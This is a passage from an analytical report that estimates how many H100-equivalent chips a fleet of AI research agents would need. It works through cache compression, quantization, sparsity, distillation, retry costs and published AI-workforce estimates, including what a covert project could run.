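### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Any model can store its cache at lower precision. V4 stores the numbers that encode a token's position in 16 bits and the rest in 8, which nearly halves the cache compared with 16 bits throughout. *ARKV* (2026) describes a more aggressive method for models that are already trained, tested on Llama 3 and Qwen3. The method cuts cache memory to a quarter, keeps about 97% of the original accuracy on questions about long texts, and runs at up to 86% of the original speed.

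If agents lost only 3% of their successes, R would rise by about 3%, which is a small increase in exchange for four times the memory. But the loss could be larger, because an agent makes over a hundred calls in a row and a question-answering test makes only one. If rounding errors gave each of 157 calls an extra 1% chance of a mistake that the agent never repaired, only about a fifth of sessions would avoid such a mistake. Agents do catch many of their own mistakes, so the real loss should be smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller from a score on single questions.

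### Moving the cache while an agent waits

An operator can copy a waiting agent's cache to the server's ordinary memory or to disk and load it back when the agent resumes. Copying doesn't change the cache's contents, so it doesn't reduce the quality of the agent's output. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary memory holds only a small proportion of the caches that long sessions produce, so DeepSeek keeps them on solid-state drives. A fleet of 1,450 agents with 5-gigabyte caches would need only about 7 terabytes of disk.

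The loading time matters more. *VeriCache* (2026) gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter model whose cache for 100,000 tokens takes 15 gigabytes. Loading it from cloud storage at 3 gigabytes a second takes 5 seconds. That delay is trivial for the agents in *Athanor*, whose reinforcement learning jobs took a median of 1.6 hours, but it would more than triple the pause for an agent that stops for two seconds to open a file.

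Frequent short pauses can also saturate the connection to the disks. A typical eight-chip server has one network card for storage, which carries up to 50 gigabytes a second. According to Wu and colleagues, V3.2 has to load about 22 gigabytes of cache for every 10^15 operations it performs on new input from their coding agents. An H100 running at 15% of its peak speed performs that many operations in 3.4 seconds, so eight of them need about 52 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the card can carry.

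In DeepSeek's system, only the input servers had been loading caches from storage. Wu and colleagues had the output servers load some of them too and pass them on over the faster network between the chips. This multiplied throughput by up to 1.87 for work without deadlines and by an average of 1.96 for live requests. A fleet of agents that call tools every few seconds therefore needs fast storage as well as enough chips.

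Keeping a cache on the chip for a couple of seconds, in case the agent returns right away, helps very little. Hong and colleagues tested software that does this, and its throughput stayed within 6% of the ordinary setup's.

### Sharing a common beginning

Research agents in one fleet often start from the same text, such as instructions, tool descriptions and a project summary. Their caches for that text are identical, so the server needs only one copy. For example, if ten agents with 100,000-token histories share the first 60,000 tokens, the reference model needs 3 gigabytes for the shared part and 2 for each agent's own part, for a total of 23 gigabytes instead of 50.

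Sharing cache entries doesn't affect quality, but agents can share them only up to the first token that differs, because each entry depends on all the tokens before it. Putting the current time or the agent's name at the top of the instructions would prevent nearly all sharing. Sharing also reduces memory reads less than it reduces storage, because each agent still has to read the shared part for every token it writes, and the chip may have to fetch that part separately for each agent.

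DeepSeek keeps V4's caches on disk so that requests with the same beginning can reuse them. One option saves disk space by leaving out the uncompressed entries for the latest tokens, which take up about eight times as much room as the compressed ones. V4-Pro then has to reprocess about 7,800 tokens each time it loads a cache (128 for each of its 61 layers). That extra work is reasonable for an agent that resumes after an hour, but not for one that resumes every ten seconds with 1,000 new tokens.

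### Shortening the history

The remaining option is to discard part of the history. Hong and colleagues compared several ways to do this on single H100 and H200 chips, using two models, two agent programs and two sets of tasks. They measured how many sessions a chip could finish per minute before the slowest tenth took ten times as long as on an idle chip.

The most familiar method has the model summarize the older part of its history once the history passes a set length. This raised throughput by 11% to 37% in five of the eight combinations and gave no gain in the other three. In the recordings, a summary typically delayed its session by 91 seconds. The trigger also doesn't depend on what other agents are doing. In one run, the chip's cache memory stayed at least 95% full for 20 minutes while no session was long enough to be summarized, and the only summary began after the shortage had passed.

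Another method, which uses fewer resources, replaces all but the ten most recent tool outputs with short placeholders. It raised throughput by 10% to 95% but lowered the agents' accuracy by 3 to 28 percentage points. An agent whose success rate drops from 35% to 25% needs 1.4 times as many attempts, which would cancel a 40% gain in throughput.

Hong and colleagues' own system, Contexture, removes only text that later steps have made obsolete. For example, if an agent reads a file again after editing it, the earlier copy can be deleted. Rules like this marked 64% of the tokens in the final histories as removable. However, removing text from the middle of a history forces the chip to reprocess everything after the cut. Removing 2,000 tokens from a 64,000-token history meant reprocessing 41,000. Contexture therefore waits to remove text until memory is running short, unless the later part of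 the cache is already gone.

It finished 20% to 73% more sessions than the best alternative other than placeholders, and its accuracy was on average 1.4 points higher than with full histories (3.7 points lower in the worst case). Most of these throughput figures come from replaying recorded sessions, in which an agent can't retrieve anything the system has removed. When Hong and colleagues ran agents live on one of the combinations, the advantage was 13%, compared with 23% in the replay. The live figure is the better guide for a fleet, and it is modest compared with the gains that changing the model's attention can bring.

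Splitting a task among several agents also keeps histories short. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) points out that operators have to provide enough memory for a cache at its largest, and that dividing the evidence among agents limits that size. A session that grows steadily to 500,000 tokens has an average history of 250,000, while five sessions that each grow to 100,000 tokens average 50,000. However, an agent may leave out something important when it hands its results to the next one.

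### When memory sets the size of the fleet

Hong and colleagues tested whether memory limits agents by cutting the cache space on one H200 from 1.5 million tokens to 0.76 million without changing its computing speed. The peak rate fell about 40%, from 0.59 to 0.35 sessions a minute.

For a whole fleet, we can compare the chips needed for storage with the chips needed for arithmetic. Of the 1,450 agents that would match a staff of 1,000, only about 550 would be writing at any moment if each wrote 42 tokens a second. A group of 32 H100s running the reference model has about 49 gigabytes per chip left for caches.

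| Average history | H100s to hold all 1,450 caches | H100s to hold the 550 in use | H100s for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 30 | 11 | 36 |
| 100,000 tokens | 149 | 56 | 36 |
| 200,000 tokens | 297 | 113 | 36 |
| 500,000 tokens | 744 | 282 | 36 |

The last column assumes that agents read 1,100 new tokens for every 444 they write, as in SemiAnalysis' recordings, and that the chips reach 15% of peak speed for input and 7% for output, as DeepSeek reported with short histories. The fleet must have enough chips for both storage and arithmetic, so its size is the larger of the two requirements. Memory sets that size once the average history passes about 25,000 tokens if every cache stays on the chips, or about 65,000 if waiting agents' caches move to disk. These chip counts are minimums. With the central Q of 20 million tokens a day, the same work takes 100 H100s at an average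 history of 100,000 tokens.

With a cache as small as V4-Pro's, both thresholds would be about ten times higher, and arithmetic would determine the size of most fleets. This doesn't justify raising Q tenfold, because the estimate of 8 to 25 million output tokens per H100 per day came from tests on V4-Pro and already includes the benefit of its small cache. A fleet running V4-Pro could use 500,000-token histories without losing much of its output. With the reference model's cache, a fleet would need about five times as many chips at that length as at 100,000 tokens.

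## How much do smaller, quantized or sparse models reduce the fleet?

Besides shrinking the cache, developers and operators can raise a chip's output by changing the model itself. They can make it sparse, so that each token uses only some of its parameters; quantize it, storing its numbers in fewer bits; or distill it, training a smaller model to imitate it. The central estimate of 20 million output tokens per H100 per day already includes part of these savings, so only the remainder can reduce the fleet further.

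### Sparse models need less arithmetic but just as much memory

The reference model is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size would use all of them and need 20 times as many operations per token. But the chips still have to hold all 1 trillion parameters of the sparse model, because the next token may need any of them.

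The model's total size therefore sets a minimum number of chips. In 8 bits the weights need 13 H100s. In 4 bits they take up 500 gigabytes, or 525 for Mistral Large 4 itself, and either way they fit on seven H100s, not counting memory for caches. Even a project with only one agent would need those seven chips to run the model at normal speed.

Seven chips would also run the model badly. They would have 60 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 12 agents with 100,000-token histories, and each chip could generate at most about 6 million tokens a day, compared with 35 million per chip in a group of 16.

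Sparsity cuts chip time by less than it cuts arithmetic. In a typical turn of a recorded coding session, the chips read about 1,100 new input tokens and write 444. On 16 H100s with 8-bit weights, writing takes at least 3.0 chip-seconds (one chip working for one second) for either a dense or a sparse model, because a full batch uses nearly all of the sparse model's experts on every pass. If the chips read input at 15% of peak speed, as DeepSeek's servers did, reading takes 7.4 chip-seconds for the dense model and 0.4 for the sparse one. The whole turn therefore takes 10.4 chip-seconds for the dense model and 3.4 for the sparse one, a threefold reduction, compared with a twentyfold reduction in arithmetic.

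A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would probably also be better than the sparse one, so the saving at equal quality is even smaller. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, by price and by score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. Mixtures of experts gave the best value at moderate and high prices. Dense models gave the best value at the lowest accuracy, but their error rate seemed to stop falling at around 40%. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each expert has to be a certain size to be useful, and they warn that the sparse models tended to be newer and may owe some of their lead to other improvements.

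### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Two common methods limit the resulting loss of accuracy. GPTQ rounds the weights in steps and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far, and AWQ rescales the most influential weights before rounding so that they lose less precision.

The table gives the memory limits for the reference model, again with 5 gigabytes of cache per agent:

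| Bits per weight | Weights | Fewest H100s that hold them | Tokens per chip per day, 16 H100s | Tokens per chip per day, 32 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | Does not fit | 13 million |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 13 million | 35 million |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 35 million | 47 million |

Four-bit weights help small fleets most. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights multiplies output by 2.8 on 16 chips but only by 1.3 on 32, where the weights already take up a smaller share of memory. If the weights took no space, the limit would be about 58 million.

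Quantizing a model to 4 bits seems at first to reduce its accuracy only slightly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested coding agents that could run their programs and see the results, and found that 4-bit weights had a limited effect on every model's final accuracy. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), the final score did not change detectably between 16 and 4 bits in any of ten test conditions, and it rose slightly in five. In the condition with the clearest signal, the 4-bit agent did worse on 33 tasks, better on 26 and equally well on 55.

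Both papers found that quantization did harm that the score didn't show. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that one model, Devstral, tried its tool in 42% of cases at full precision but in only 27% with AWQ and 21% with GPTQ. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* argues that the unchanged score is falsely reassuring, since an agent can make a number of mistakes and still finish the task. Harder work may leave less room for mistakes. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a study by Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow generation but 10% to 15% on the accuracy of real-world applications.

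These losses raise R for a fleet. If 4-bit weights cut a 35% success rate by 15% of its value, to about 30%, R rises by a factor of 1.18, which would cancel more than half of the gain on 32 chips. The flat scores don't rule out such a loss. In seven of the ten conditions, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* showed only that the score changed by less than 7.5 points in either direction, and a 7.5-point drop from 35% would raise R by a factor of 1.27.

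### Which savings multiply

Sparsity and quantization speed up different parts of an agent's turn. On 16 H100s, one turn takes the following number of chip-seconds, assuming that writing runs at its memory limit:

| Model | Reading 1,100 tokens | Writing 444 tokens | Whole turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 bits | 7.4 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| Dense, 4 bits | 7.4 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Sparse, 8 bits | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
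| Sparse, 4 bits | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Sparsity alone shrinks the fleet by a factor of 3.1 and 4-bit weights alone by 1.2, but together they shrink it by about 7, nearly twice the product of the two. Quantization helps a dense model little because the model spends most of its time processing input, but it helps much more once sparsity has sped up that step. The table assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit models in *Beyond Accuracy* used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs about half as fast on an H100, so the last row would be closer to 1.8 with 16-bit arithmetic.

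The gains from smaller weights and smaller caches also multiply. On 16 H100s, 4-bit weights raise the output limit by a factor of 2.8 and halving every cache doubles it, so doing both raises it by a factor of 5.6.

Quantization saves little memory once distillation has made a model small, at least in large groups of chips. A 27-billion-parameter model stored in 8 bits takes up 27 of the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s, so cutting it to 4 bits frees about 1% of the memory.

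The larger overlap is between the savings above and Q. The central value of 20 million rests partly on tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is already sparse and stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so multiplying that value by the savings would count them twice. From there, an operator can gain much more only with a smaller model or better software.

### How much skill survives distillation

In the simplest form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce a large "teacher" model's answers. Agents are instead trained on records of whole work sessions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a teacher updating a software project to work with a new release of a library. The record mixes accidents, facts about that project and habits that would help on any project. Developers filter out the first two, turn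 the habits into a debugging strategy and build it into the student. The survey treats competence as a property of the complete agent in a particular environment and on a particular budget. A session record is only evidence of that competence, so a student can imitate the teacher's sessions closely and still fail where the teacher would have recovered.

Running a teacher model and its student on the same long research tasks would measure the loss cleanly. Wang and colleagues made a looser comparison, giving equal budgets to Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different developers. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. With a budget equal to the cost of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. Sol's results varied little from run to run, so more runs added little, whereas the best result from the Qwen teams kept improving as more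 teams ran.

In one of those tasks, agents had to write a computer-checkable proof of Carleson's theorem, a result in mathematical analysis. Eight Qwen teams, with 80 small agents in total, scored 52.0 out of 100. Five large Sol agents scored 47.9 for the same money, so there were 16 small agents for each large one.

However, equal spending doesn't mean equal hardware, because Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by GPU time and Sol by its list price per token, which includes OpenAI's profit. A dense model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 billion operations per token, about half as many as the reference model. If Sol were the size of the reference model and each agent wrote a similar number of tokens, the Qwen teams would have used more than eight times as much arithmetic to get a slightly better score. Sol may be several times larger than that, but it would have to be very large for the small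 model to need fewer chips on this task.

Small models can also have large caches. The 32-billion-parameter model in *VeriCache* needs 15 gigabytes for a 100,000-token history, three times as much as the reference model. Even when spread over a large group of H100s, it could write at most about 19 million tokens per chip per day with histories that long, compared with 35 million for the reference model on 32 chips. A smaller model therefore saves chips on long research sessions only if its cache is also small.

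### When a cheaper model needs more chips

Suppose a piece of research takes ten steps and a large model gets each one right 90% of the time, so it finishes the whole piece in 35% of attempts. If a review takes half as many tokens as an attempt, R is 4.3. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and 20 million tokens per chip per day, 1,000 researcher-equivalents then need 107 H100s.

A small model that writes twice as many tokens per chip and gets each step right 85% of the time finishes 20% of attempts. Replacing the large model with it raises R to 7.6 and shrinks the fleet only to 95 chips. At 80% per step, the small model finishes 11% of attempts, R rises to 14 and the fleet grows to 175 chips. The two models need the same number of chips when the small model's success rate per attempt is half the large model's.

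*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models on the same principle, dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. The principle also applies to thinking time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on five coding tasks. On one of them, with only the original bug report as instructions, the model succeeded 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. Low effort would save tokens on that task only if it used less than half as many per attempt, even ignoring the work of checking. On three of the other four tasks, the model nearly always succeeded at any setting, so extra thinking would mostly have wasted chip time.

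A cheaper model can make many attempts for the price of one by a more expensive model, but retries help only if the cheaper model can do the task. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, an open-weight model, so GLM could fail 150 times for each success and still cost less than Astra succeeding at the first attempt. Part of that difference is OpenAI's margin, which doesn't affect how many chips the task needs. A METR note, *metrics of model ability* (2026), points out that the cost of reaching a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score. If it can't, the task is not counted in N.

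An operator can avoid much of this by mixing models. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, found that models could reliably answer nearly two thirds of the questions for about a cent each, and that spending more helped only on the rest. A fleet could give routine work to a small model and keep the large one for hard problems, if it can identify the hard problems with little compute.

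### What a covert project could run

Any project can run an open-weight model, but Edwards and Emberson found in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues had also found that closed models reached the highest scores, while open models offered the best value at low and middle prices.

A four-month lag can matter because agents have been improving quickly. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in the seven months to October. At a steady rate of improvement, it would have been about 20% four months before October. If a review takes half as much compute as an attempt, R would be 7.5 instead of 4.3, so a project running a model four months behind would need about 1.75 times as many chips for the same accepted work. The true penalty could be larger or smaller,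 because Epoch AI didn't measure the lag on research tasks, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed.

The lag also means that some tasks can't be done at all, and for now even the best models can't do many tasks. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

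### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

A project that waited would need fewer chips for the same work. Estimates of how many fewer are based on prices and vary widely.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier study | Price per token at a fixed score | 2023 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, depending on the score |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 13 times |
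| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Price per token at equal capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | Up to July 2026 | Not established |

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026), with Luke Emberson, looked for the cheapest model and setting that reached a given score. In the report's most striking example, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents, roughly 1/725 of the price. Tabarrok (2026) repeats the example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

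*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) builds the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers. It estimates how list prices across the whole market vary with a model's capability and tracks that relationship over time. The price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or by 29% to 59% under other reasonable methods, but it didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu's figure and Roodman's can both be right, because the lowest price for a given score can drop sharply while the rest of the market barely moves. A covert project would choose the cheapest model that could do the work, so Roodman's method is more relevant here.

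A per-token index also misses changes in the number of tokens each task takes. In an August version, Zhu reported a falling price per completed task, but he withdrew that result in November. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest options. In *Razavi-Bench*, the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply, but the cost of a fully correct answer to any one question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

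Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a case in which the price per token rose. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, another used about 5 million to reach the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost more. If the higher price reflects a larger model, the number of chips needed also fell by much less than a factor of nine.

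Most of these price falls can't be used directly to count chips. Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by comparing closed models with open ones, whose prices should be close to the cost of the hardware because anyone can offer them. They attributed the extra fall in closed models' prices to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open models' trend by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year from better software, models and training.

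Only the threefold gain counts for this calculation, because a covert project that owns its chips doesn't pay anyone else's profit margin, and a better chip is already counted as more H100-equivalents. If the trend held, work that needs 100 H100s today would need about 33 in a year and 11 in two. The threefold figure includes gains from distillation, mixtures of experts and better training data, so applying it on top of separate savings for a sparse or distilled model would again count those savings twice.

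The rate also seems to depend on how new a capability is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter when that score was first reached and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates cut costs by factors of about 75 and 5. Research agents are near the frontier, so the price of their work should be falling at the faster rate, but Roodman and Emberson suggest that part of the early fall is a scarcity premium disappearing. Some developers also tune models for popular benchmarks, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is.

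Chan and colleagues expect that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold over "months or years" on the same chips. That would take about 1.8 years if efficiency improved 13-fold a year, or 4.2 years if it improved threefold a year.

A project that had to keep up with a frontier laboratory could not get all of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

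### Models that fit on a home computer

The smallest fleets would not need data center chips. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Scher considers AI systems of this size especially hard to detect.

Wang and colleagues' results give a fair idea of what such a model can do. On their graph task, one Qwen agent scored 52 out of 100 on average and a team of ten scored 79. Qwen agents also improved a structural design. On the proof of Carleson's theorem, a lone agent averaged 3.5 out of 100, and the best of 100 lone agents reached only 19. A program scored every task, so the results support using small models for tuning and optimization but don't show whether they can pick a research question or judge an unclear result.

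Memory limits how much of this work one card can do. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A cache as large as the one in *VeriCache* takes another 15 gigabytes for a 100,000-token history, so the card has room for one agent. It would have to read about 29 gigabytes per token, which limits it to about 63 tokens a second, or 5.4 million a day. At the 11% success rate from the example above, the small model uses about 7 million tokens for each researcher-day of accepted work. One card would then supply at most three quarters of a researcher-equivalent, and only on tasks the model can do.

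## What do published estimates say, and what chip counts do they imply?

Several writers have estimated how many AI workers a given stock of chips could run, most of them to project how large a company's or the world's AI workforce might become. The number that matters for a covert project is H100e per 1,000 researcher-equivalents. None of the writers reports it, so the figures below come from dividing their published chip counts by their worker counts. This report's central values so far (2 million output tokens per accepted researcher-day and 20 million per H100 per day) give a figure of 100.

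### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

The best-documented estimate is Epoch AI's October 2025 figure for OpenAI's total computing capacity. Working from reports in The Information, Epoch AI put it at 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of that, or 480,000 H100e, ran models for users. At the utilization Epoch AI assumes, those chips perform roughly 10^25 operations a day, enough for GPT-5 to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens.

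Epoch AI checked this against usage. ChatGPT's users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and on that trend they would have sent about 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for outside software that calls the model directly, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

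That amounts to 80 million workers at the thinking-speed exchange rate, and 2.4 to 24 million at the rate based on METR's tasks. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range on a log scale, so the thinking-speed figure mainly widens the interval.

Running 7 million workers on 480,000 H100e works out to 69 H100e per 1,000 workers. The ends of the interval give 1.6 and 1,200 H100e per 1,000. In the formula N × T × R ÷ Q, Epoch AI's medians imply a T of 2.7 million tokens, a Q of 40 million and an R of 1.

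The earlier chip count of 1.1 million holds up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which relies mainly on the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed, estimates that the company had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Steady growth between those dates would have passed 1.2 million around the end of September 2025. If half of the December total ran models for users, as Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest, the same method would give almost 13 million workers at the end of 2025. The number of chips per 1,000 workers would still be 69, because a bigger fleet raises the chip count and the worker count in the same proportion.

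Other parts of the estimate are less certain. A long written answer takes about 1,000 tokens, so 4,000 per message presumably includes hidden reasoning, input text or both, and any input would inflate the output estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's disclosed capacity probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those might add 25% to the total. If the usage figure includes those customers' tokens, about 755,000 chips produced all the tokens it counts, and the result rises from 69 to about 108 H100e per 1,000. A Q of 40 million is also high for agents with long histories. At 20 million, Epoch AI's workers would need about 136 H100e per 1,000.

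### The same method with researchers' tasks

Chan and colleagues follow Epoch AI's method in the supplement to their September 2026 paper. They take OpenAI's capacity as about 10^13 tokens a day and divide it by RE-Bench's figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. The result is 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with their tenfold margin of error. They conclude that one developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

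The estimate of 20 million researchers doesn't include a chip count. If they ran on the 480,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in Epoch AI's calculation, every 1,000 researchers would need 24 H100e, with a range of 2.4 to 240. The estimate uses 10^13 tokens, which is only an order of magnitude, so the result is sensitive to rounding. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens would give 38 million researchers and about 13 H100e per 1,000.

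Workers in Chan and colleagues' calculation need about a third as many chips as those in Epoch AI's, although both calculations concern the same company. Chan and colleagues' T is lower by a factor of 5.4, but their Q is also lower, by a factor of 1.9, which offsets part of the reduction in chips.

### Eight-hour workers on chips that never stop

In the newsletter post *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed bases the estimate on prices instead of tokens. In METR's time-horizon study, about $80 of model use at list prices matched about 13 hours of human labor, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert work corresponds to half an hour on an H100, for tasks that models can already do. Nvidia's installed base at the end of 2024 was about 4 million H100e, which caseymilkweed concludes could replace 8 million people, or about 1% of the world's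 knowledge workers.

That is 500 H100e per 1,000 workers, but it assumes the chips run only eight hours a day. A thousand experts working eight-hour days work 8,000 hours a day in total, which takes 4,000 H100-hours, and 167 chips running 24 hours a day can supply that.

01.me makes the same choice in an estimate from early 2026. It starts with a world stock of 6 million H200-equivalents and assigns 60% of them, 3.6 million, to running models. Each server of eight delivers 1,500 tokens a second, after halving to leave spare commercial capacity. A digital employee writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, so each server supports 15 employees and all the servers together support 6.8 million. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so this comes to about 530 H100e per 1,000 employees. If the servers also ran through the night, each could do the work of 45 employees, and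 the figure would drop to about 180.

01.me also assumes that input takes no chip time because it is cached. DeepSeek's servers spent about two fifths of their capacity on reading input, so this assumption is optimistic for chat, though it is closer to the truth for agents that reuse nearly all of their input. A bigger problem is that 01.me equates one employee with 100 tokens a second, which measures how fast a model writes, so an agent that needs twice as many tokens to do the same job would still count as one employee.

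### AI 2027's copies

AI 2027 forecasts that in the first quarter of 2027 a leading company will run 300,000 copies of its research model on 400,000 H100e, or 800,000 H100e if the chips are measured by memory bandwidth. Each copy would generate 230 tokens a second, which the forecast estimates is about 20 times the speed of human thought. Dividing 400,000 H100e by 300,000 copies gives about 1,300 H100e per 1,000 copies.

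A copy that works this fast all day writes about 20 million tokens, which is 40 researcher-days of work at Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. All 300,000 copies would do the work of 12 million researchers, so the requirement would be 34 H100e per 1,000 researcher-equivalents. For the last quarter of 2027, AI 2027 forecasts 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second on 1 million H100e. That comes to 1,700 H100e per 1,000 copies, but only 22 per 1,000 researcher-equivalents.

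Those figures come from a memory calculation, and the chips may not do arithmetic fast enough to reach them. The model has 10 trillion active parameters, so each token takes about 20 trillion operations. Generating 69 million tokens a second would then take about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second, which is 1.7 times the peak 8-bit speed of 400,000 H100s. Chips that run twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers could do this at 87% of their peak, but Epoch AI assumes that real fleets reach 30% at best. At 30%, the 34 H100e per 1,000 researchers would rise to about 100 with 4-bit arithmetic and 200 with 8-bit. A sparser model that performed as well would need less arithmetic.

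### Measuring chips against brains

Epoch AI also applies the brain-speed exchange rate to OpenAI's chips. At that rate, 10^25 operations a day would run only about 100,000 workers, or 4,800 H100e per 1,000 workers.

Epoch AI writes that this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio of the two published numbers, 7 million and 100,000, is 70. A factor of 500 would fit a workforce of 50 million. It may come from comparing means, though this is a guess. A lopsided distribution with a median of 7 million and Epoch AI's wide interval has a mean of roughly 50 million, because a few enormous values pull it up.

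Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the 100,000 brains compute for 24 hours a day and Epoch AI's 7 million workers think for only eight. Counting eight-hour days for the brains as well raises their number to about 350,000, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20 and the requirement to about 1,400 H100e per 1,000.

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The number of copies depends on the size of the training run, so calculating chips per researcher requires specifying how much computation that run takes.

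### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table adjusts all the estimates to the same hours, with researchers working eight hours a day and chips running 24. For AI 2027, it also counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's day of work.

| Estimate | Chips | Workers | H100e per 1,000, dividing directly | H100e per 1,000, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 480,000 H100e (Epoch AI's count) | 20 million | 24 | 24 |
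| AI 2027, early 2027 | 400,000 H100e | 300,000 copies | 1,300 | 34 |
| Epoch AI | 480,000 H100e | 7 million | 69 | 69 |
| caseymilkweed | 4 million H100e | 8 million | 500 | 170 |
| 01.me | 3.6 million H200s | 6.8 million | 530 | 180 |
| Brain speed, from Epoch AI | 480,000 H100e | 100,000 | 4,800 | 1,400 |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from how each writer defines a worker. Adjusted to the same working hours and excluding the brain-based estimate, the figures range from 24 to 180, a factor of between seven and eight. None includes a retry factor (R). An R of 4 would move the range to roughly 100 to 700, but it would overcorrect caseymilkweed's figure, which covers only tasks that models complete reliably.

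Estimating chip counts from prices introduces a larger uncertainty than the table shows. RE-Bench's average run used 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost $123, according to the passage that caseymilkweed quotes. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid for an H100, $123 would rent about two chips for a day. If one run is one researcher-day, 1,000 researchers would need about 2,000 H100s, compared with 24 when estimated from Chan and colleagues' token count for the same runs.

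Several things push the price-based number up. The agents read 58 tokens for each one they wrote, and METR noted that proper caching could have made the runs much cheaper. List prices also include the developer's profit. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, 20 million output tokens would sell for $400, while a chip that produced that many in a day would cost $60 a day to rent. Either margins on tokens are very large, or the closed frontier models produce far fewer tokens per chip than the reference model does, and we can't tell from prices which is the bigger factor. Caseymilkweed's 170 also depends on the chip rental rate, and would be about 820 at $2.50 an hour instead of Amazon's rate.

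### Shared inputs, and the price of an expert

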